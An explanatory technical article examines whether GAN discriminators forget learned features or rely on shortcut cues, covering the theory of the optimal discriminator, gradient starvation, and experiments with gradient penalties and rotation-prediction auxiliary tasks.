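# Discriminator forgetting and shortcut learning in GANs, and whether self-supervised tasks prevent them

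## How a GAN discriminator learns, and what forgetting and shortcuts are

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that turns random noise into new data, most often images. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does.

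The generator never receives real images. It learns about them only through the discriminator, so the images it generates depend on which features the discriminator has learned. Since 2018, several research groups have argued that discriminators lose useful features during training, or never need them because an easier cue is enough. To prevent this, they give the discriminator a second task, typically predicting the angle by which an image has been rotated. Whether this works depends a good deal on the definition of "lose" and the measurement used.

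### Two networks and one value function

The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers from a fixed distribution $p_z$ and returns an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. A single quantity, the value function, scores the game:

$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

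The first term averages over real images and rises as $D$ gives them outputs closer to 1. The second averages over generated images and rises as $D$ gives them outputs closer to 0. The discriminator maximises $V$, and the generator minimises $V$ but can influence only the second term. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines $V$ as the discriminator's payoff in a zero-sum game. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) reverses these roles, but this is a sign error and the game is the same.

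Ideally one would train the discriminator to its optimum before every change to the generator. That takes too much computation and, on a finite dataset, leads to overfitting, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between the two networks. They draw a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real images and move the discriminator's weights a small step up the gradient of $V$. Then they draw fresh noise and move the generator's weights a small step down the gradient. The generator's gradient is passed back through the discriminator, so it depends on how changing each pixel of $G(z)$ would change $D$'s output. If $D$'s output does not depend on some property of the image, the generator gets no gradient for changing that property.

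In practice, the generator is usually trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. Early in training, its images are so poor that $D$ scores them near 0, where $\log(1-D)$ barely changes with the input to the usual logistic output unit. For an image that scores 0.01, the slope with respect to that input is only 0.01 in magnitude, compared with 0.99 for $\log D$. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend the "non-saturating" $\log D$ version, which keeps the same equilibrium.

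### A classification task that keeps changing

An ordinary image classifier trains on a fixed dataset. A GAN discriminator trains half on real images, which are fixed, and half on generated images, whose distribution changes with every update to the generator. Its task is therefore non-stationary, meaning that the data change during training.

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, describe GAN training as continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks. Task $t$ is to separate the real distribution from $p_g^t$, the generator's distribution at iteration $t$. The current generator can produce samples only from $p_g^t$, so the discriminator trains on no generated images from earlier tasks unless someone has stored them.

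How much this matters depends on how much the tasks differ. If the generator settled on one distribution, the sequence would become a single task. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves that training converges to a local equilibrium when the generator changes slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up, though its assumptions exclude networks with the common ReLU activation. On real data, the generator may not settle. Thanh-Tung and Tran cite observations by Fedus and colleagues that on many datasets the distance between the generated and real distributions does not decrease during training.

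### Three things called forgetting

Neural networks that learn tasks in sequence tend to forget the earlier ones, because new weight updates overwrite what earlier updates stored. In the GAN version, called discriminator forgetting, the discriminator loses features or decision boundaries that it learned earlier in training. Researchers use "forgetting" for at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

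Thanh-Tung and Tran mostly use "forgetting" to mean that the discriminator misclassifies old generated samples. For example, a discriminator might give a batch of generated images low scores, then score the same batch as real thousands of updates later. The generator can then drift back to making such images. Researchers can test for this by saving generated images and having the discriminator score them again later in training.

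Chen and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean that the discriminator loses information about real images. At some point in training, its internal features distinguish dogs from lorries, although nobody trained it to do so, and later they do so less well. Thanh-Tung and Tran use the word in a related way, for real samples that are far from anything the generator currently makes. The discriminator can separate these samples from generated images so easily that it learns no useful features of them.

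Forgetting can also mean that the discriminator stops penalising a fault after the generator has corrected it. Suppose early generated faces had eyes at different heights, the discriminator learned to penalise this, and the generator fixed it. Eye height no longer helps to distinguish real images from generated ones, and Chen and colleagues point out that training gives the discriminator no incentive to keep a representation that does not help with the current distinction. A direct test would be to put the fault back into current images by hand and check whether the score drops. This kind of forgetting is not obviously harmful. It has no effect while the generated eyes stay level, but if they drift, the discriminator has to learn the feature again, and the cycle can repeat.

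A discriminator's features and its scores can deteriorate separately. After a small change of weights, its last layer may score old generated images as real while its middle layers still hold class information. It may also go on rejecting old images by a crude cue, such as overall colour, while its features carry less and less information about what the images show. Old generated images tend to have many faults at once, so a correct low score for them is weak evidence that the discriminator still responds to any particular fault.

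### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or look at the position. The network learned to use position, so its accuracy stayed high on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

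Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the problem to discriminative learning in general, which picks up any feature that reliably separates the classes. They add that cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. This applies to GANs because maximising $V$ over $D$ amounts to minimising a two-class cross-entropy.

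The usual example of a shortcut in image classifiers is texture: a standard network labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that such networks generally favor texture. They removed one cue at a time, rather than pitting texture against shape in one picture, and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet50, a common image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away and 83% when they shuffled the image in large blocks, which destroys global shape. It kept 28% when they shuffled the image in small blocks, which also breaks up local shape. So the network seems to rely mainly on local shape, at least for these images, most of which the researchers had picked because a ResNet50 classified them with high confidence.

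Both accounts need adapting for a GAN. An object classifier is meant to rely on shape and may use texture instead, but a discriminator needs both, because a generator can get either wrong. The discriminator's job is to find any difference between real and generated images, so it has no obvious "intended rule" to miss. In a GAN, a shortcut is better defined as a cue that is enough to separate real from generated images now but gives the generator little information about the structure and texture of real images. For example, if every generated image had a faint regular grid of brighter pixels, a discriminator could reach perfect accuracy by detecting the grid. Its gradient would help the generator remove the grid but not correct other errors, such as a dog with five legs.

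A classifier's dataset never changes, so the classifier can keep using grass to recognize cows. Shortcuts are less likely to persist in a GAN, because the generator trains to remove whatever cue the discriminator relies on. Once the generator stops producing a grid pattern, for example, the discriminator has to find another cue. A shortcut does lasting damage only if the generator cannot remove it, or if the discriminator forgets other features while relying on it.

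### Self-supervised tasks

Self-supervised learning trains a network on labels that come from the data, without human annotation. The artificial task, called a pretext task, matters only for the features the network must learn to solve it. Researchers have trained networks to restore the colours of a grey photograph, or to predict where one patch of an image lies relative to another. In the jigsaw task, which *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes alongside rotation, the network identifies the permutation used to scramble an image's patches.

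*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) introduced rotation prediction. The method rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains a network to predict which rotation was applied. People usually photograph things upright, so a network that can find a horse's head and legs can determine the rotation, but this doesn't work for pictures that show only round objects. Rotations by multiples of 90 degrees also have the advantage that a program can produce them by flipping and transposing the pixel grid, without resampling. Rescaling leaves faint traces that a network could detect instead of using the image's content, so pretext tasks have shortcuts too.

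The features were useful for recognising objects. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Gidaris and colleagues froze the first two blocks of a rotation-trained network and trained a third block with class labels. This network classified 91.16% of test images correctly, compared with 92.80% for the same network trained entirely with labels and 72.50% when the frozen blocks had random weights. In a four-block network, a classifier trained on the second block's features reached 89.06%, but one trained on the last block's features reached only 61.73%, presumably because the later layers had specialised in rotation and discarded other information about the image.

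Rotation prediction is appealing for GANs because the correct angle of a rotated real photograph does not depend on the generator, so this part of the discriminator's task stays the same as the generated images change. Chen and colleagues used this idea in SS-GAN, which adds rotation prediction to the losses of both the discriminator and the generator.

### Mode collapse and the usual stabilisers

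Mode collapse is another failure in GAN training, in which the generator produces only a small part of the variety in the data, sometimes just a few prototype images. Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that mode collapse and forgetting make each other worse. In their account, when generated images cluster in one place, the discriminator can easily separate them from most real ones, so it learns little about the rest of the data and gives the generator no gradient that would spread its images out.

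Most GANs keep the discriminator's output from changing too steeply with its input. A gradient penalty does this with an extra loss term. In the original version, from Gulrajani and colleagues' *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), the term is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u[(\lVert\nabla D(u)\rVert-1)^2]$, where $u$ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated image and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Later versions push the gradient's norm towards 0 instead of 1. Spectral normalisation, from Miyato and colleagues' *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. With standard activation functions, no change in the input can then produce a larger change in the output. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains that this limit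 holds everywhere, whereas a penalty acts only at the points where training applies it. Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that gradient penalties themselves reduce forgetting, so a fair test of a self-supervised task has to keep the penalty fixed.

### Measuring the images and measuring the discriminator

Most of the training comparisons rest on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. One passes real and generated images (50,000 generated ones in the original protocol) through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and records the activations of its last pooling layer. With $\mu_r,\Sigma_r$ and $\mu_g,\Sigma_g$ as the means and covariance matrices of the real and generated activations,

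$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better. Heusel and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of faces, so it does detect severe damage.

FID compares only means and covariances, so two plainly different sets of points can have a Fréchet distance of exactly 0. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Because FID is a single number, it also cannot distinguish unrealistic images from images with too little variety. The score clearly depends on the number of images too. When Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of real ImageNet photographs against the full training set, 10,000 images got 4.13, 30,000 got 1.37 and 50,000 got 0.85. They take this as proof that a low FID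 does not require good coverage of the data, which seems a little strong, since a perfect generator would also produce a random subset. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 images for most datasets and 3,000 for one, so their scores are hard to compare with scores from 50,000.

Models compared at the same sample size can still be ranked unfairly, because FID's bias differs from model to model. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed case in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order. Differences in how software resizes images can also shift the score by several points on identical data, according to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026). *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that training a network for recognition makes its features insensitive to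 variations in texture and sharpness that people notice. FID may therefore understate the faults that a discriminator that relies on a narrow cue would leave uncorrected.

FID measures the generator's images, so an auxiliary task could lower it for reasons unrelated to forgetting. To examine the discriminator itself, researchers use linear probes, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers freeze the network, feed it labelled images, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from one layer's activations. Accuracy on new images indicates how much information about the labels a linear classifier can extract from that layer. Chen and colleagues do this for each block of the discriminator at intervals during GAN training, with ImageNet or CIFAR-10 classes as labels. A fall in accuracy may mean that the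 layer has lost the information, or only that a linear classifier can no longer extract it. High accuracy does not show that the discriminator uses the information to separate real images from generated ones.

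## Theory: why a discriminator may drop features it has learned

The theoretical case for discriminator forgetting starts from a result by Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived the best possible discriminator for any fixed generator. This discriminator's output depends only on how generated images currently differ from real ones, so it does not need features that the generator has already matched. If forgetting does harm, it is because real networks fall short of this ideal discriminator.

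### The optimal discriminator

Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated images. The value function is then a single integral over images:

$$V(D,G)=\int \big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\big]\,dx$$

Suppose that $D$ can take any value at each $x$, whatever its values elsewhere. One can then maximise the expression in brackets separately for every image. With $a=p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $b=p_g(x)$, the derivative of $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y-b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y=a/(a+b)$. The optimal discriminator is therefore

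$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

An image that is three times as likely under the real distribution as under the generator's gets a score of 0.75. Discriminator networks usually compute an unbounded number, the logit, and squash it into a probability with the logistic function. Undoing the squashing gives

$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

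so the optimal logit is a log likelihood ratio. If an image consists of features that are independent of each other in both distributions, the ratio is a product and the logit is a sum, with one term per feature. A feature that is equally common in real and generated images contributes $\log 1=0$. When the generator is perfect, every term is zero and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image.

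### An example with two features

Suppose images have only two features, structure and texture, and each is either right or wrong. In real images, each feature is right with probability 0.95, independently of the other. At stage 1 of training, each is right in generated images with probability 0.5. By stage 2, the generator has learned structure, which is now right with probability 0.95, but the probability for texture is still 0.5.

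An image with wrong structure and right texture has probability $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$ among real images and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ among stage-1 generated images, so its optimal score is $0.0475/0.2975\approx0.16$. At stage 2, its probability among generated images falls to $0.05\times0.5=0.025$, so its optimal score rises to $0.0475/0.0725\approx0.66$.

| Image | Optimal score at stage 1 | Optimal score at stage 2 |
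|---|---|---|
| Structure right, texture right | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Structure wrong, texture right | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Structure right, texture wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Structure wrong, texture wrong | 0.01 | 0.09 |

At stage 2 the optimal discriminator gives an image with wrong structure the same score as one with right structure. A discriminator that kept its stage-1 scores would get $V\approx-1.22$ at stage 2, against $-1.10$ for the optimum, because it would score generated images with correct structure too high and the few real images with faulty structure too low. Training therefore pushes the discriminator to remove the old structure term.

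The change is gradual. If the generator had reached only 0.90 on structure, the image with the wrong structure would score 0.49 and the image with both features right would score 0.67.

However, the optimal discriminator still uses every feature that differs between real and generated images. At stage 1 it uses both, and a discriminator that used only texture would do worse. The formula therefore explains why a discriminator would drop a matched feature, but not why it would take a shortcut and neglect an unmatched one. The exception is a cue that separates real from generated images perfectly. The optimal score is then 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one, and a discriminator can reach these scores using that cue alone or together with other features. The discriminator that training produces then depends on gradient descent.

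### Why gradient descent favours the easiest cue

Define the margin $m$ of a training image as its logit if the image is real, and minus its logit if it is generated. A large positive margin means a confident, correct answer. The logistic loss, which is the two-class cross-entropy that GANs use, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose the logit contains a term $w\,s$, where $s$ is a structural feature with the value 0.5 on some real image. The gradient on $w$ from this image has size

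$$\frac{0.5}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start of training, with $m=0$, this is 0.25. If the discriminator then learns an easy cue that raises the margin to 4, the value falls to about 0.009, roughly 28 times smaller. The structural feature is just as informative as before, but the discriminator already classifies the image correctly, so the image contributes almost nothing to learning that feature.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation, and they mention GAN discriminators as one case of the two-class problem they analyse. In their model, every example of a class has one feature and only some also have a second, although both features perfectly predict the class. If 10% of examples have the second feature and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident in the class, its confidence on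 an example with only the rarer feature is at most 72%. They also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It correctly classified 100% of test images altered in the same way but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that the network never learned features such as whiskers, but the accuracy shows only that its output did not depend on them.

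*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation formally. Let $z_j$ be the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training and $s_i$ the strength of feature $i$ in the data. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if $dz_j/d(s_i^2)<0$, meaning that strengthening feature $i$ weakens the response to feature $j$. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength are coupled, for networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their weights. It also demonstrates the effect in a small example with two curved clouds of points. When the clouds interlock slightly, a network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. After a small shift that lets a straight line separate them, the network ignores the vertical axis. Penalising large logits restores the curved boundary, as one would expect if the large margin was the problem.

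Starvation concerns what happens after a network has learned one cue, while simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simple cue first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. In one test they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not affect them, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In another test, small networks relied on a simple feature even though this lowered their accuracy. Given a simple feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and several complex ones that always did, they used only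 the simple one and got about 95% of test examples right, compared with 100% without the simple feature.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a milder version of this effect. They trained a network on data with an easy feature, which a single linear layer could read, and a hard feature, which required computing a parity. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network still relied mainly on the easy feature when that feature matched the label 80% of the time, but it learned the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless.

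So the bias is strong but not absolute. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models a learner as minimising the bits needed to describe its predictor plus the bits needed to correct the predictor's errors on $N$ examples. If a complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits of correction per example, it makes the total shorter only when there are more than 10,000 examples. A GAN discriminator gets new generated images at every step, but the generator keeps changing, so the discriminator may rarely see enough examples of one task to favour a complex feature. If the shortcut already separates the two classes perfectly, the complex feature saves no correction bits, however large $N$ is.

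The optimiser matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) credits Vasudeva and colleagues with showing that, in deep linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one after another, strongest first, while an idealised version of the newer optimiser Muon learns them all at once. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the noise from small training batches brings back the one-at-a-time pattern. Chen and colleagues trained SS-GAN with a different optimiser, Adam, so neither result applies to it directly, but they suggest that simplicity bias depends partly on training choices.

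All of these experiments used fixed datasets, and they show networks failing to learn a feature rather than losing one they had learned. A tiny gradient slows learning, but it also leaves existing weights nearly unchanged. A starved feature is therefore erased only if something else changes its weights, such as weight decay or updates driven by the easy cue. In a GAN, starvation should also end once the generator removes that cue, because margins then fall and the gradients on other features recover.

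### Chen and colleagues' argument

Chen and colleagues apply the idea of sequential tasks to image content, suggesting that levels of detail, structure and texture be treated as different tasks. They argue that if the generator learns global structure first, the discriminator will build whatever representation penalises the current generator efficiently, because training does not reward it for keeping any other. The two-feature example is a small version of this argument, which holds for matched features.

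They add that the optimal discriminator for a perfect generator outputs a constant 0.5, so it needs no meaningful features. This is true but weak support, because a perfect generator no longer needs guidance, so a discriminator that has forgotten everything by then does no damage. Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018) note in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, a shorter version of the same work, that current GANs are far from the optimal solution.

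The argument also assumes the logistic loss, while the experiments use the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$. The best output under the hinge loss is $+1$ wherever an image is more likely to be real and $-1$ wherever it is more likely to be generated. In the two-feature example, the best output for the image with wrong structure and right texture goes from $-1$ at stage 1 to $+1$ at stage 2, so the point about matched features still holds. The point about the perfect generator changes, because when the two distributions are equal, every output between $-1$ and $+1$ gives the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't push the discriminator towards a constant output, and it favours neither keeping nor erasing the learned features.

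Chen and colleagues also suggest that a regularised discriminator "might ignore all but the minor features" that separate real from generated images. They do not explain why, but a limit on the discriminator's slope is one possible reason. Suppose structure $s$ and texture $t$ are each coded as $+1$ for right and $-1$ for wrong, and the discriminator outputs $w_s s+w_t t$ with $w_s^2+w_t^2\le1$. The weights that maximise the difference between its average outputs on real and generated images are 0.71 for each feature at stage 1, and 0 for structure and 1 for texture at stage 2. Any slope used for structure would be unavailable for texture, so the limit increases the benefit of dropping the matched feature. As the generator improves, the remaining differences become more minor.

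But the same limit counteracts starvation, because it stops an easy cue from producing a large margin. If the limit holds the margin at 1, the gradient on the structural weight in the earlier calculation is 0.13 instead of 0.009. Regularisation could therefore increase or reduce forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran expect a gradient penalty to reduce it.

### When dropping a feature does harm

Chen and colleagues name two ways forgetting could hurt training: the discriminator lacks meaningful features to guide the generator, and the generator can return to old images that fool the discriminator. The lack of guidance is not a problem at stage 2 of the example, because the generator already gets structure right and needs feedback on texture, which the discriminator provides.

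The remaining risk is that the generator relapses and gets structure wrong again. Once the discriminator ignores structure, the generator gets no gradient that would keep structure right, and updates that improve texture may disturb it because both depend on the same weights. An optimal discriminator depends only on the generator's current distribution, $p_g$, so the structure term would return as soon as structure worsened. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that $p_g$ converges to the real distribution if capacity is unlimited, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the changes to $p_g$ are sufficiently small. Under these conditions forgetting is both optimal and harmless, and it does harm only if the generator relapses faster than the discriminator relearns structure.

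The gradient that leads a discriminator to relearn a dropped feature grows as the generator relapses. For a stage-2 discriminator with a logistic loss, the same $\pm1$ coding and a weight of zero on structure, the gradient on that weight is about $0.75\,(0.95-q)$ when the generator's rate of correct structure falls from 0.95 to $q$. A small slip to 0.90 gives 0.04, and a full relapse to 0.5 gives 0.34, not far below the 0.45 that an untrained discriminator would get at stage 1. A large relapse should therefore be short-lived, provided that the discriminator's hidden layers still compute the structural feature and only the final weight has fallen to zero.

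The formula for $D^*$ doesn't show whether discriminators drop features they have learned, because it doesn't describe their internal representations. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers to recognise the shape, texture or colour of objects and then tried to read the unused features from the upper layers. Accuracy was lower than in an untrained network but still above chance, so training had suppressed these features without removing them. The parity feature could be read reliably only when the network was using it. If discriminators behave similarly, they would keep traces of simple features such as colour but have to relearn more complicated ones, such as the arrangement of an animal's legs, almost from scratch.

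A discriminator trained by gradient steps can permanently lose abilities that an optimal one always has. Li, Madry and colleagues (2017) show this in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, using a GAN small enough to analyse exactly. The data are numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, the generator adjusts the centres of two such curves, and the discriminator labels numbers as real if they fall inside either of two intervals. They proved that with an optimal discriminator at every step, the generator converges from essentially any start in which its two centres are apart. With ordinary gradient steps it often failed to converge, even when the discriminator took many more steps than the generator. One cause was what they call discriminator collapse. If an interval lies where generated numbers outnumber real ones, gradient steps shrink it to zero width,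 after which it can never reopen and gives the generator no gradient. This happens even when the generator is fixed, so a changing task is not the cause. The example is artificial, since few networks are built from intervals.

The generator learns from the slope of $D$ around its own images, but the formula for the optimal discriminator fixes $D$ only where real or generated images occur. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) points out that when training uses a finite set of samples, the optimal discriminator is not unique away from them, so its gradient there is undefined unless one also models the network that computes it. Two discriminators could agree on the score of every training image and still give the generator different gradients, for example if one responds to structure and the other to a faint grid of pixels.

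## Small controlled experiments on forgetting

With two-dimensional data, one can plot a discriminator's output at any point, including in regions with no current samples. Thanh-Tung and Tran did this for a standard test problem whose real points come from eight small Gaussian clusters spaced around a circle. The generator and discriminator each had two hidden layers of 64 units and were trained by plain gradient descent with the non-saturating loss.

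The generator put nearly all its points in one clump. The discriminator gave low scores around the clump and higher scores further away, whether or not any real points were there. The gradients at the generated points therefore pointed in roughly the same direction, and the clump moved together instead of spreading out. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator scored the generator's points from iteration 3,000 as real, and the clump circled the ring indefinitely. *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (Mangalam and Garg, 2021) reports the same behavior with two clusters. The generator moved back and forth between them, and the discriminator's score at a fixed real point also rose and fell.

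Discriminators can forget old samples. The ring experiment provides little evidence about whether they also forget features, because a point with two coordinates has hardly any features to forget. The result also depends on the optimiser. When Thanh-Tung and Tran replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which image GANs normally use, the discriminator's slopes became much steadier.

### Lines through real images

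Images have too many coordinates to plot a discriminator's output over all of them, so Thanh-Tung and Tran plotted it along single directions. They took a real image $x$ and a random direction $u$ of length 1, and computed $f(k)=D(x+ku)$ for $k$ from $-100$ to $100$. Moving either way adds noise to the image, so a good discriminator should have a peak at $k=0$. They call a discriminator directionally monotonic if its output only rises or only falls along some direction in a large neighbourhood of the real image. A generated image that moved in that direction to increase the discriminator's output would go past the real image instead of stopping there.

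The experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used small fully connected networks and plain gradient descent. At iteration 100,000, the discriminator's output fell along the chosen direction for every real digit plotted, and at iteration 200,000 it rose along that direction. The generated digits kept changing shape, and all ten runs behaved this way.

They then trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with Adam. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the discriminator's output was not monotonic. Many real images were at peaks of this output, and the generator produced recognisable faces. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator's output almost only rose at one stage of training and almost only fell at another, and the generated images kept changing. Tiny networks and plain gradient descent therefore make the problem worse, but it can occur without them.

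These plots are a fairly indirect test of forgetting. A step of 100 in a random direction changes a typical MNIST pixel by about 3, but black and white differ by at most 2, so much of each curve covers noise that no trained generator would produce. Also, a missing peak at a real image is a sign of forgetting only if the discriminator once had a peak there, and Thanh-Tung and Tran say that these discriminators underfit the data. The reversal of the slope is better evidence of forgetting.

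### Two causes, and how gradient penalties help

Thanh-Tung and Tran give two causes of forgetting. The discriminator no longer trains on old generated images, and its successive tasks differ so much that weights suited to the current generator are wrong for earlier ones.

Thanh-Tung and Tran illustrate forgetting with a tiny GAN. The only real example is the number 0, the only generated example is a number $\theta$, and the discriminator has one hidden layer with weights between $-1$ and $1$. They prove that the discriminator that best separates the two examples is monotonic. For example, suppose it has two hidden units, each of which outputs $x$ for positive inputs and $0.1x$ for negative ones, and that $\theta=1$. The best discriminator then scores the real example 0 and the generated one $-2$, but it scores the point $-1$ at $+0.2$. If the generator produced $-1$ earlier, that old sample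 now scores higher than the real example. A discriminator whose two units have input weights of opposite sign could have a peak at 0, but it would score the current generated example $-0.9$ instead of $-2$, so training moves the discriminator away from this solution. The generator and discriminator end up oscillating. When Thanh-Tung and Tran added one old generated example to the training data, the discriminator developed a peak at 0 and the oscillation nearly stopped.

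A gradient penalty can make each real image a local peak in the discriminator's score without using old samples. The discriminator then gives lower scores to generated images on any side of a real one. It can use the same knowledge wherever the generator moves, so learning new tasks doesn't require overwriting it. The R1 version adds $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2]$ over real images. This makes the output flat at each real image, and because training also raises the scores of real images, the flat point becomes a peak. R1 doesn't constrain the gradient elsewhere, and on MNIST some very noisy images still scored higher than real ones. Another version applies the same penalty at points on the lines between real and generated images. This makes the score rise gradually from generated images to real ones, which widens the peaks.

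With either penalty, or with the original one that pushes the slope towards 1, every real MNIST digit in the plots was at a peak throughout training. These runs used Adam, but when Adam was used without a penalty, the generated digits still changed from one number to another.

Thanh-Tung and Tran also tested old samples directly by saving some generated digits and tracking their scores from iteration 10,000 to 200,000, using plain gradient descent. The scores fluctuated seemingly at random without a penalty, but stayed below 0.5 with the penalty between real and generated images. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces forgetting of old samples, although part of the effect may be that a steadier generator leaves the discriminator with less to forget. When they made the penalty ten times weaker, the peaks became narrow and the generator showed mild mode collapse without forgetting,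 so mode collapse does not always come from forgetting.

Their explanation of momentum is less convincing. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one, which they describe as a simple memory of earlier tasks. But in their MNIST experiments with Adam, they set this fraction to 0.5, so a gradient's weight falls below a thousandth after ten steps. The discriminator on the ring needed to retain information about points from 500 iterations earlier. Adam also rescales the step for each parameter, which may have steadied the slopes instead.

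They also propose multiplying the loss on real images by 10, so that real images far from the generated ones have more influence on the discriminator. On CIFAR-10 this raised DCGAN's Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, from 2.05 to 3.38 on average over ten runs. A gradient penalty alone gave 2.71. However, the baseline was very poor. Mangalam and Garg got 5.97 from a plain DCGAN, and they report that the remedy did worse than a plain DCGAN on CIFAR-10, but give no figure.

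### A classifier that switches tasks

Chen and colleagues tested for feature forgetting in an ordinary classifier instead of a GAN. They trained it on ten one-against-all tasks from CIFAR-10, where the network predicts whether an image belongs to one particular class. They switched to the next class every 1,000 steps and returned to the first after 10,000. At each switch, accuracy fell almost to 0.5, the level of random guessing, and it was no better in the second cycle than in the first. When they added rotation prediction, accuracy no longer fell to 0.5, and it was higher in the second cycle than in the first.

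Each switch changes the labels, so the drops in accuracy are not evidence that the network has lost features. Suppose half the test images show the target class and the rest come evenly from the other nine. A network that has learned to identify aeroplanes without error classifies every car as a negative. When the target changes to cars, it gets all the cars wrong, along with the aeroplanes, which are a ninth of the other half. Its accuracy is then 44%, even if its features distinguish all ten classes perfectly.

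The second cycle is more informative because a network that had kept useful features would only need to adjust its last layer, so it should relearn aeroplanes faster than it first learned them. Chen and colleagues found no speedup and concluded that the network carried no useful information from task to task. Their conclusion is reasonable, but freezing the features after each task and training a new last layer on them would have tested it more directly.

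The results with rotation prediction are harder to interpret. Rotation labels don't indicate which class is now the target, so accuracy should still fall to about 44% at the moment of the switch. Presumably Chen and colleagues measured it some steps later, when a network with good features had already adjusted. By the second cycle, the network had done 10,000 steps of rotation training. It may have improved because its features kept getting better, rather than because it retained features from the first cycle. Either effect would be useful in a GAN, but only retention would remedy forgetting.

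The analogy with a GAN is also loose. The classifier gets an entirely new target every 1,000 steps, while a generator changes slightly at each step. And in a GAN, the correct label for an image never changes, even if an earlier version of the generator produced it.

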